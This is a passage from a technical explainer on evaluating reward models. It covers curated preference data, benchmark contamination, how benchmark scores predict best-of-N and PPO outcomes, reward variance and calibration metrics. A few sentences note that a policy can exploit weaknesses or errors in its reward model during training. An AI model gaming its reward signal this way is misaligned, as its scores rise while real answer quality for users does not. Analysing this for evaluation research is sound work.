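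The new model scores higher than the retrained Llama model at every level, by 11 points on Easy, 24 on Normal and 40 on Hard. Under the rough model, the estimated effect of content rises from 0.57 to 1.64, and the effect of style falls from 0.59 to 0.39. Reweighting the old data had changed only the effect of style. The curated pairs seem to have mostly improved the model's judgment of content, which now outweighs the remaining style bias.

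Results with other base models are less impressive. Qwen3 8B trained on the same 26 million pairs reaches only 82.6 on RM-Bench, 10 points below Llama. Liu and colleagues also trained four Gemma models on their curated data, and the two from the Gemma 2 family have counterparts in *Patterning in Practice* that learned from version 0.2:

| Base model | RM-Bench, version 0.2 data | RM-Bench, curated data | RewardBench 2, version 0.2 data | RewardBench 2, curated data |
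|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1 | 92.8 | 77.9 | 84.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.9 | 86.1 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.9 | 76.2 | 71.5 | 66.6 |

The RM-Bench gain remains with all three base models. The RewardBench 2 gain halves for Llama, nearly disappears for the larger Gemma and becomes a loss for the smaller one. Two teams with different training settings produced these figures, and they may not have computed the RewardBench 2 average the same way, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, the version 0.2 data seems to hurt scores much less on RewardBench 2 than on RM-Bench.

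### Whether prompts or labels made the difference

The new data differs from the old in size, range of prompts and label quality. Liu and colleagues built it in a way that makes it possible to partly separate these factors.

They started from the 80,000 pairs of version 0.2 and worked in two stages. The first stage had eight rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Language models describe each pair: the kind of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what the user wants, and how to judge the answers.
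2. Human annotators label a small share of the pairs. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they make the final decision themselves.
3. The team trains a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tests it on the human-labelled ones.
4. For each pair, the team looks for similar ones in the unchecked pool. An error brings in eight new pairs. If the model was right with confidence p, it brings in 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a confidence of 60% brings in four and 90% brings in one.
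5. Several language models label the new pairs by vote, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts.

The first stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage processed tens of millions more without human annotators. The team trained a separate "gold" reward model only on human-verified pairs, and kept a pair if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage.

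A wider range of prompts did little by itself to improve scores. A reward model trained on nearly all the popular public preference datasets averaged 68.9 over seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data also brought almost no improvement. But about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8B model to beat the previous best open reward model, which has 70B parameters.

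The clearest evidence comes from using the same pairs in different ways. These are average benchmark scores at the start and after the eight rounds:

| Treatment of the pairs | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus the discarded pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

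Reversing the labels of discarded pairs adds another 4 points, so many of the original labels must have been wrong. In a separate check of the second stage, people agreed with 92% of the reversals. Human effort helped mainly when annotators had good tools. Annotation raised the average by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure with search engines and language models.

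The evidence therefore only weakly supports the narrow-prompt explanation. Bad labels explain more, at least for this collection, though broad prompts may well be necessary for good labels to help. Wang and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. With Llama 3.3 70B as the base model, training on their roughly 8,000 multilingual pairs gave a score of 82.4 on RM-Bench, compared with 73.6 for Skywork's much larger version 0.2 set. Three to five human specialists labelled each multilingual pair.

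### Overlap between the new data and the tests

Twenty-six million pairs from more than 40 public sources could easily contain test items, and the first Skywork dataset had contained RewardBench prompts. Liu and colleagues removed every training pair that shared 13 consecutive words with the first prompt of any item in the benchmarks they used. This rule is looser than the seven-word rule used for version 0.2, and it can't detect prompts shorter than 13 words.

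They later ran a stricter check for shared runs of 5 to 13 words in the prompts and both answers. They used a language model to discard matches that were only common phrases, and concluded that none of the new matches was real contamination. They also allowed no overlap in the human-labelled pairs. This search is more thorough than most developers report, but the team gives no match counts for individual benchmarks, and the search would still miss reworded copies.

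It is harder to rule out that the training data resembles the benchmarks without copying them. Liu and colleagues dropped pairs when annotators couldn't decide between the answers, and about three quarters of the pairs have an objectively better answer. Benchmark designers choose their pairs in much the same way, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason clean preferences help so much on benchmarks. The data source matters too. Of all the single datasets they tried, a set of 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes gave the best score on PPE Preference (69.4), which also consists of Chatbot Arena votes, and one of the worst on RM-Bench (58.4).

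There is still a good argument that the gains are mostly real. Liu and colleagues combined the language models that had labelled their data into a single judge, which scored 89.0 on RM-Bench and 83.2 on RewardBench 2. The new 8B model scores 92.8 and 84.1. A reward model that had learned its labellers' judgment would score close to the judge without any special fit to the tests.

RewardBench 2 is the cleanest check because it came out after the team had run its main data experiments, so it couldn't have influenced them. On this benchmark, the 8B Llama model scores 12 points higher than the released version 0.2 model but only 6 points higher than the retrained one.

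## Checking whether benchmark scores predict results in use

The new Skywork model beats the old one on all seven benchmarks, but developers need to know whether it will lead to better answers in use. A benchmark can predict this well for best-of-N sampling and badly for reinforcement learning, or the reverse, because the two use the reward model differently. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model only has to rank a handful of finished answers. In reinforcement learning, its scores guide thousands of small changes to a language model, called the policy, and the answers the reward model has to judge change during training.

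### Best-of-N sampling

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling. A fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests: GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, HumanEval+ for code, BIG-Bench Hard for reasoning, PopQA for facts, IFEval for precise instructions and AlpacaEval 2 for chat. Each reward model picked its top-scoring answer to each prompt, and the team graded only those picks. The average grade of a reward model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score.

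The Factuality domain best predicted the average grade. The Math domain predicted results in mathematics and code well. Focus and Ties were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

The team deliberately chose a weak generator. They also tried Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and the finished version of Tulu 3 8B, but too many of the 16 answers were correct for the choice among them to matter much. If a generator gets 95% of its answers right and its mistakes fall at random, all 16 answers will be right on 44% of prompts, and every reward model will look equally good on those prompts. The 0.87 therefore applies to a generator that often fails, and is weak evidence about picking the best answer from a strong model whose mistakes are rare and subtle.

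The 113 models also covered a wide range of quality, which raises any correlation. Malik and colleagues list individual results for the 17 models that they also used in reinforcement learning. Across all 17, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 results is 0.92. Without the three models that the team deliberately spoiled, it falls to 0.66. The same 14 models make it possible to compare five benchmarks:

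| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 results, 14 models |
|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 0.88 |
| PPE Correctness | 0.85 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.66 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 |

RewardBench is the worst predictor, and the three best are tests on which the gains of the older leaderboard models mostly disappeared. Fourteen models are too few to establish the exact order, and PPE Correctness has an advantage because it takes some of its prompts from MATH and IFEval. Still, the table gives some reason to trust the newer tests over RewardBench when their results differ.

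The comparison between Tulu and Skywork training data supports the same conclusion. Switching to the Skywork data raised the scores on both RewardBenches, but in best-of-16 sampling it lowered the average grade by about 4 points, from 53.6 and 53.0 for the two Tulu models to 49.2. A developer who chose by either total would have picked the worse model for these tasks. The domain scores would have been a better guide, because the Skywork data raised Focus and Safety, which the seven tests barely measure, and lowered Factuality, the best predictor.

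### Seventeen reinforcement-learning runs

For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm, with a penalty that discourages the policy from drifting too far from its starting behaviour. All 17 runs started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used prompts from the Tulu preference mix. The team graded each policy on nine tests and reported its best checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training).

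The starting policy averaged 54.1. A version trained by DPO on the Tulu preference data, with no separate reward model, averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, training data includes the Tulu mix | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
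| Deliberately spoiled | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first row differ by 19 points on RewardBench 2, but their policies differ by only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6, the second lowest of the nine. Within this group, the benchmark was no help in choosing a reward model. It did separate these nine from the three spoiled models, which scored 42.0 or less and all produced worse policies.

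The Llama-based reward models have the three highest RewardBench 2 scores. They also produced three of the four weakest policies, not counting the spoiled group's worst two. The top scorer, at 72.9, produced a policy that averaged 54.5, only 0.4 points above its starting score. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, the chain of models a model descends from. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training, so even a small difference in ancestry seems to matter. Rerunning the training with these reward models and a weaker drift penalty didn't close the gap.

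The same three reward models were the best of all 17 at best-of-16 sampling, which is odd because Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote those answers too. They could evidently judge the policy's answers at the start of training. The problem must come from how PPO uses their scores, or from the new kinds of answers the policy writes as it changes.

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models tend to prefer answers from their own model family. They had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, and Llama-based reward models ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did. This preference could push a Tulu policy to imitate Llama's style without making it more accurate. The team didn't test whether this happened in the PPO runs.

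The effect of training prompts is less certain. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data had the right lineage, but their policies did 1 to 4 points worse than those in the first row. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the prompts in the reward model's training data and those in PPO. But these two models also did badly in best-of-16 sampling, which involves no PPO prompts, so the Skywork data may cover less of what these tasks need. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model rather than downloading the finished reward model.

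A later experiment found a much closer link between test scores and PPO results. *Probing Preference Representations* describes ten reward models, built on two sizes of Llama Instruct and trained on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs. The researchers used each one to train the same Llama policy, then measured how often the trained policy's answers beat the original's. For each of six qualities, such as correctness and harmlessness, the correlation between this win rate and the reward model's score on their own benchmark was above 0.8.

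Unlike RewardBench, that benchmark freezes the reward model and trains a small classifier to predict each quality from the model's internal representation of an answer. But the agreement may be due as much to the choice of reward models as to this design. All ten were trained with the same recipe on different amounts of data, so lineage and the source of the prompts hardly varied. Those factors made the predictions less accurate in the Tulu experiment.

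### What people preferred in the PPE study

Malik and colleagues graded their policies on standard tests. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, the paper that introduced PPE, had people judge the results. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in four steps:

1. Llama wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena.
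2. The reward model scored the answers. The highest-scoring one became the chosen answer, and one at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The random ranks were the same for all nine reward models.
3. The team trained Llama on these pairs with DPO.
4. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine resulting policies and three unmodified Llama models without seeing their names, and cast 12,190 votes in six days.

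The resulting Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, while the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 1178. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so the 44-point gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring policies means the higher one would win about 56% of votes between them. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly below the original model, though the differences were within the margin of error.

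Frick and colleagues found that RewardBench scores had a negative correlation with the Arena scores, so reward models that ranked higher on RewardBench tended to produce policies that people liked less. The five reward models whose RewardBench scores appear in the Skywork papers illustrate this:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Arena score of its policy |
|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias 8B | 89.0 | 1200 |
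| InternLM2-20B | 90.2 | 1173 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 1189 |
| Skywork 8B, version 0.1 | 92.5 | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B, version 0.1 | 93.8 | 1173 |

The best predictor was accuracy on PPE's human-preference pairs, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weakness in its reward model during training, so one bad category can do more damage than a good average score would indicate.

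The negative correlation is striking, but a different choice of nine reward models could easily have changed its size, and perhaps its sign. The nine used all came from the top of the leaderboard, where scores are close together, and each Arena score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

The PPE result also somewhat overstates how well PPE predicts results in use. Its preference pairs, the final votes and most of the training prompts come from the same website. The team also compared dozens of combinations of metric and category on only nine reward models. With nine unrelated pairs of numbers, chance alone produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the best of many combinations will look better than it is, just as the best of many models does when picked by test score.

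### How much of the possible gain a policy loses

A real experiment has no perfect reward model to compare with, so it can't show how much better a policy could have been. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, got around this by letting one reward model play the part of the truth. They measured policy regret, the performance lost by training against an imperfect reward model instead of the true one. In practice they computed the share of the possible gain that a policy keeps:

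$$\text{share kept} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here J is a policy's average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised against the imperfect reward model, and π* is the policy optimised against the true reward. If J is 2.0 for π₀, 4.0 for π and 5.0 for π*, then π achieves two thirds of the possible gain.

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on Llama 3 8B Instruct, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much of the possible gain in true reward remained when optimizing against the copy instead. The correlation between this measure and accuracy on RewardBench's pairs was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes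 led to very different results.

A simple model shows what accuracy would mean if errors were pure noise. Suppose the score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, only a fraction d of a point of true reward. Working through the equations of Wen and colleagues gives:

$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

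Here σ_r is the spread of the true rewards, σ is the spread of the noise, and π in the second formula is the constant 3.14159.... An accuracy of 90% gives d = 0.90, 75% gives 0.50, and 60% gives 0.10. Under these assumptions, two reward models with the same accuracy would work equally well.

Wen and colleagues found outliers that don't fit this model. In best-of-N sampling, the true reward levelled off as N grew for some pairs of reward models but fell for others of similar accuracy. A fall means the errors are concentrated among the answers with the highest scores, rather than being independent noise.

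Their experiments also suggest how to build a more predictive test. For PPO, the most informative pairs compare a very good answer with a middling one, because the policy soon stops producing bad answers. For best-of-N sampling, comparing a middling answer with a poor one worked better. When the total number of answers to score was fixed, using more answers per prompt usually helped more than using more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test grew.

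Calibration barely predicted results in use. Expected calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, had a correlation of only 0.17 with best-of-N results and 0.06 with PPO results. This makes sense for best-of-N sampling, where confidence doesn't affect which answer is chosen, but calibration does matter when someone acts on the confidence itself.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

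PPO also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if its scores differ too little between the answers the policy is likely to write (low reward variance).

Suppose a policy names Canberra as the capital of Australia with probability p and Sydney otherwise. Training adjusts the log-odds of Canberra, and the slope is how fast the average score rises as those log-odds rise:

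$$\text{variance} = p(1-p)\,(r_C - r_S)^2, \qquad \text{slope} = p(1-p)\,(r_C - r_S)$$

r_C and r_S are the scores for Canberra and Sydney. Let p be one half. One reward model gives the two answers 0.90 and 0.10, so the variance is 0.16 and the slope is 0.20. Another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, so the variance is 0.0001 and the slope is 0.005. Both rank the answers correctly and would get full marks on a benchmark. But with the same learning rate and no drift penalty, the second model would take 40 times as long to move the policy the same distance towards Canberra.

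Multiplying the second model's scores by 40 would fix this example, and Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But rescaling doesn't help if most of a reward model's score range covers answers that the policy rarely writes. Suppose a reward model gives Canberra 1.00, Sydney 0.98 and gibberish −1.00. A policy that often writes gibberish gets a strong signal to stop, while a better policy that only answers Canberra or Sydney gets almost no signal to prefer Canberra. A reward model's usefulness for training therefore depends on the policy, and no single benchmark score can describe it.

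For language models in general, Razin and colleagues proved that as the variance shrinks, the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit is ten times higher. Their proofs assume exact gradients, but real training estimates gradients from samples, so they also ran experiments.

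They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, with ArmoRM standing in for the truth. Five reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers by other models. For a sixth, the team took ArmoRM's scores and squeezed them together without changing their order. These are three of the six:

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
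|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM's order with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model with perfect accuracy raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them artificial, and Razin and colleagues note that the artificial model is partly responsible for the negative correlation with accuracy.

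Accuracy still matters in longer training. Training on an imperfect reward model could beat training on the true reward in the first couple of passes, but the gains levelled off sooner and could later reverse. In a separate experiment with public reward models, one that scored only 65.4 on RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy. Its scores rose the most during training, but the true reward didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

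In the table, the order of the first two reward models depends on whose answers are in the test. The second would score 13 points higher on a benchmark made of other models' answers, although the first is better at judging answers from the policy it has to train. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own answers, but their reward models differed only in how many labels the team had reversed. Reversing labels probably makes a reward model similarly worse at judging all models' answers, so their experiment was unlikely to show such a benefit.

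Best-of-N sampling avoids the low-variance problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin et al. show that a reward model with perfect accuracy is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. This helps explain why Malik et al. and Wen et al. found that accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than it predicts PPO results.

### What a poor correlation can mean

When reward models produce policies that perform about equally well, as the nine matched models in the Tulu experiment did, no benchmark can rank those policies reliably. A near-zero correlation in such a group isn't evidence against the benchmark.

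When results differ, comparing the two uses helps to find the cause. A reward model that picks well among the policy's answers but fails to improve the policy in training, like the three Llama-based ones, is probably mismatched with the policy. If the training log shows that the scores it assigns barely rise during PPO, low reward variance is the likely cause. If those scores rise steadily while independent test results stay flat, the policy is probably learning to exploit the reward model's errors. Neither pattern shows that anyone overfit the benchmark.

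A poor result in best-of-N sampling is stronger evidence about the benchmark, because the policy doesn't change and the scale of the scores doesn't matter. Even then, the benchmark may measure a real skill that the task doesn't need. For example, the Skywork data improved Focus and Safety, but maths, coding and trivia questions rarely test those skills. The RewardBench total is the wrong measure for that use, whether or not the reward model's developers overfit to the benchmark.

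Showing overfitting would require a task that needs the skill the benchmark claims to measure. For Focus, a developer could collect prompts on which a language model often drifts off topic, then have reward models trained on Skywork and Tulu data each pick the best of the model's 16 answers to each prompt. Neither Malik and colleagues nor Frick and colleagues ran such a test. Overfitting to RewardBench could explain the negative correlation in the PPE study, but so could a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, or voters who care about different qualities than RewardBench measures.

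## When a fall in accuracy makes confidence scores unreliable

Someone using a reward model might send every judgment with confidence below 80% to a human reviewer. That rule works only if the model is calibrated on the data it is judging. A model whose accuracy drops from 94% on one test to 68% on another may or may not be calibrated on the second.

### Three ways to measure calibration

Suppose a reward model compares ten pairs of answers. It is 90% confident in five of its choices and 60% confident in the other five.

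| Confidence | Judgments | Right | Share right | Error in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points too high |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 20 points too low |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the 90% point is below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident there, and the 60% point is above it, so the model is underconfident there.

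Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into a single number. It sorts the judgments into bins by confidence and averages the size of the errors, weighting each bin by its share of the judgments:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\bigr|$$

In the example, half of 30 plus half of 20 gives an ECE of 25 points.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right choice as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

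$$\frac{3 \times 0.1^2 + 2 \times 0.9^2 + 4 \times 0.4^2 + 1 \times 0.6^2}{10} = 0.265$$

Lower is better. Giving 50% to every choice would score 0.25, so this model's confidence is worse than no information at all.

ECE and the Brier score can disagree. A model that gives 70% to every choice and gets seven out of ten right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which judgments to check. Its Brier score is 0.21, where a perfect score is 0. Small samples also inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model makes six judgments at 50% confidence, the share it gets right will differ from 50% by about 16 percentage points on average, through chance alone.

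Benchmarks record which answer in each pair is better. If a calibration test uses only the model's probability for that answer, the predicted event happens every time, and every bin shows an observed frequency of 100%. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate uncertainty in reward models, avoids this by counting each pair in both directions, so a 90% prediction that A beats B also counts as a 10% prediction that B beats A. Using the confidence in whichever answer the model prefers, as in the example above, gives the same ECE if the bins match.

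### Confidence for two answers and for four

With Canberra at 2.0 and Sydney at 0.5, the Bradley-Terry formula gives Canberra 82% confidence. RewardBench 2 has four answers to most prompts, and the softmax function extends the same idea to them:

$$P(A \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)} + e^{r(C)} + e^{r(D)}}$$

If Melbourne and Perth also score 0.5, like Sydney, Canberra has a 60% probability of being the best answer, but still an 82% probability of beating each of the other three individually.

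Pairwise confidence therefore has to be compared with pairwise accuracy, and four-answer confidence with best-of-four accuracy. Suppose the model picks the correct answer on 60% of prompts like this one. It is calibrated, but comparing its 82% pairwise confidence with its 60% best-of-four accuracy would make it look overconfident by 22 points. Comparing a model's confidence on RewardBench pairs with its RewardBench 2 score is the same mistake.

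Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) prove in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that good calibration in one format doesn't guarantee it in the other. Suppose users rank three answers to a political question, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. A third of them rank the answers from left to right, a third from right to left, and the rest divide equally among the other four orders. Users then split evenly on every pair, so a reward model that gives all three answers the same score is perfectly calibrated on pairs. A softmax over those scores gives each answer a 33% chance of being ranked first, but only 17% of users rank the centrist answer first.

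### Lower accuracy with good or bad calibration

A model can lose accuracy and stay calibrated. If it gets 94% of easy pairs right with 94% confidence, and 68% of hard pairs right with 68% confidence, it is less useful on the hard pairs, but a user can still trust its confidence on both.

The trouble comes when confidence doesn't fall along with accuracy. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a simple lower limit:

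$$\text{ECE} \;\ge\; \bigl|\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\bigr|$$

Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, but not in ECE, which averages the sizes of the errors. The ECE is therefore always at least as large as that difference. In the ten-judgment example, mean confidence is 75% and accuracy is 70%, so the ECE must be at least 5 points, but it is 25.

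The older Skywork model's pairwise accuracy is 94.3% on RewardBench but 67.6% on RM-Bench. If its mean confidence stays at about 94% on RM-Bench, its ECE there is at least about 26 points. If its mean confidence falls to match its accuracy, its ECE could be as low as zero. The published scores don't include confidence, so we can't tell which case applies.

A limit of zero doesn't prove that the model is well calibrated on every kind of pair, because calibration depends on the mix of data. Suppose the older Skywork model gave 67.6% confidence to every RM-Bench pair. Its ECE would be zero, but its accuracy is only 42.1% on the Hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. If a user's data contained mostly Hard pairs, the model would be overconfident by up to 25.5 points.

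Measuring accuracy on new data requires labels, even though measuring mean confidence doesn't. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, old labels and unlabelled new data can't guarantee calibration on the new data. In their example, two new datasets look identical to a judge, but 25% of the answers are correct in one and 75% in the other. Any single confidence value the judge gives for both must therefore be off by at least 25 percentage points on one of them.

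### Why training can leave confidence too high

The Bradley-Terry loss is one reason to expect confidence to stay high. Even after a reward model ranks a training pair correctly, widening the gap between the two scores still lowers the loss. Doubling the gap from 1.5 to 3.0 cuts the loss from 0.20 to 0.05, and doubling it again cuts the loss to 0.002, where the model's confidence is 99.8%. If the model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores always lowers the loss, so no finite scale minimizes it.

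Conflicting labels can stop this growth. Suppose 10% of the labels on a certain kind of pair contradict the rest, and the model can't distinguish the pairs with those labels from the others. The average loss is then lowest at a gap of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence. Widening the gap to 6.0 would nearly double the average loss, from 0.33 to 0.60, because the loss on the contradicting pairs would rise so much.

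Consistent labeling mistakes don't limit confidence in this way. If an older reward model labels the data and always prefers long answers, the new model can learn that rule and become very confident in it. ArmoRM's method of pairing the best and worst of five answers, used for most of the first Skywork dataset, produces fairly consistent labels and leaves out close pairs, for which a confidence near 50% would be right. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) describes a related weakness in the loss, which treats all pairs alike regardless of how much better one answer is than the other.

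Developers may also want wide gaps between scores, which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes as helpful in reinforcement learning because they give the policy a stronger signal. This fits the earlier finding that training is slow when the scores of likely answers differ too little. But the scale that trains a policy fastest may not give accurate probabilities.

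Even so, a reward model won't necessarily be overconfident on a harder test. Training usually stops after one or two passes through the data, which limits how large the score gaps can grow. Hard pairs may also produce small gaps. When two answers differ by a single word, a reward model may give them almost the same score, so its confidence would fall to near 50% along with its accuracy.

RM-Bench could separate these possibilities. A model that relies on style may score the wrong answer much higher than the right one on Hard pairs, so confident mistakes should be more common there than on Normal pairs, where the styles match. A plot of confidence against accuracy for each difficulty level would test this.

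### Calibration on RewardBench itself

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports one of the lowest ECE figures for a reward model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models to give a probability to each rating from 1 to 9 instead of producing one score. The chance that answer A beats answer B is then the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. In a second version, OPRM-RgFT, they added labels for answer quality and trained the model to put most of its probability on ratings 1–3 for bad answers, 4–6 for normal answers and 7–9 for good answers.

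They measured calibration on RewardBench with ten bins:

| Model | Accuracy in the calibration test | ECE | Pairwise accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, without this training | 69.6% | 26.7% | – |
| OPRM-32B | 81.0% | 10.6% | 91.3% |
| OPRM-RgFT-32B | 90.9% | 5.2% | 88.9% |

The first two columns measure how well the models sort single answers into bad, normal and good. The extra training used labels for this task, so it improved both measures even though it lowered pairwise accuracy by 2.4 points. An ECE of 5.18% is a good result for sorting single answers, but it doesn't measure whether the model is right in 80% of the pairs to which it gives 80% confidence.

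The low ECE on RewardBench is also weak evidence of calibration on new data. The training set included Skywork's preference pairs, and both versions of that dataset match hundreds of RewardBench prompts. The researchers leave RewardBench out of one of their averages because of known contamination. Even without contamination, a low ECE on one test wouldn't automatically carry over to another. By the lower limit above, the model's mean confidence on RewardBench must be within 5.2 points of its 90.9% accuracy, or at least 85.7%. If its mean confidence stayed that high on a test where its accuracy was only 70%, its ECE would rise to at least 15.7 points.

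*RewardUQ* comes closer to testing ordinary preference probabilities. The researchers trained reward models from the Qwen3 family on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 preference pairs, and evaluated them on RewardBench. They plotted reliability diagrams for two of the models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and ECE was below 10 points for both with all four methods of estimating uncertainty. Standard preference training therefore doesn't always produce severe overconfidence.

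This result is limited because the researchers chose their training settings partly for good calibration, keeping only those with an ECE below 5 points on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. A developer who chooses settings by accuracy alone could easily get a worse result. RewardBench also contains many easy pairs, so a confident model has fewer chances to be wrong there than on RM-Bench.

The results on model size are mixed. The smaller model gave more probabilities near 50%, but when it was confident, it tended to be slightly too confident. Across the wider experiments, increasing model size brought smaller and smaller gains in the researchers' combined score, which rewards confident correct choices and penalises confident wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to greater overconfidence in larger models.

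*RewardUQ* also addresses a weakness of single scores. A small score difference can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that they are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. All four methods therefore give each score a range. Suppose Canberra scores 2.0 and Sydney 0.5, each plus or minus 0.5. The difference is then between 0.5 and 2.5, which puts the probability that Canberra is preferred between 62% and 92%. A good method should widen the range on unfamiliar data.

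The ranges had a calibration error below 1 point in the evaluation. But that measure counts only cases where the true frequency falls outside the range, so a range from 0% to 100% would have no error. A low error is useful only if the ranges are also narrow enough to guide a decision.

### Calibration on RewardBench 2

Thies and colleagues measured calibration on RewardBench 2. They used the softmax to turn each reward model's scores for the four answers to a prompt into probabilities, then compared these with how often the answer the model chose was correct. They left out the Ties domain, where several answers can be correct. Models with lower expected calibration error tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strong but not perfect, so two models with similar accuracy can still differ in calibration.

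This is consistent with weaker models staying too confident. If a weaker model's confidence fell in step with its accuracy, its ECE could be as low as a strong model's. But ECE measures only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that is not confident enough can also have a high ECE. Suppose a reward model scores every answer between 0 and 1. Even if it gives the correct answer 1 and the three wrong ones 0, the softmax gives the correct answer a probability of only 48%, which is the highest confidence the model can reach. If it picks the correct answer 90% of the time, its ECE is at least 42 points, all of it from underconfidence. Developers train reward models on different score scales, so some of the variation in ECE may come from those differences.

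The correlation also varied by domain and was strongest for Focus and Safety and weakest for Math and Precise Instruction Following. Thies and colleagues suggest that an answer can be partly on topic or partly safe, so confidence can follow quality more gradually. In mathematics or under a strict rule, one small error makes the whole answer wrong. For example, if an emoji must follow every sentence, an answer that includes one after only nine of its ten sentences fails, even though it looks very similar to a correct answer.

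Domain size may also explain part of this pattern. Focus and Safety together have 945 of the 1,763 prompts outside Ties, while Math and Precise Instruction Following together have 343. If the ECE is calculated over all the prompts pooled together, the larger domains affect it more, so their scores will tend to correlate with it more closely. Scores in the small domains are also noisier, which weakens any correlation.

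The comparison is between different models on one benchmark. It doesn't follow a single model from RewardBench to RewardBench 2, so it can't show that any model became less calibrated on the newer test.

### Confidence stated by judges

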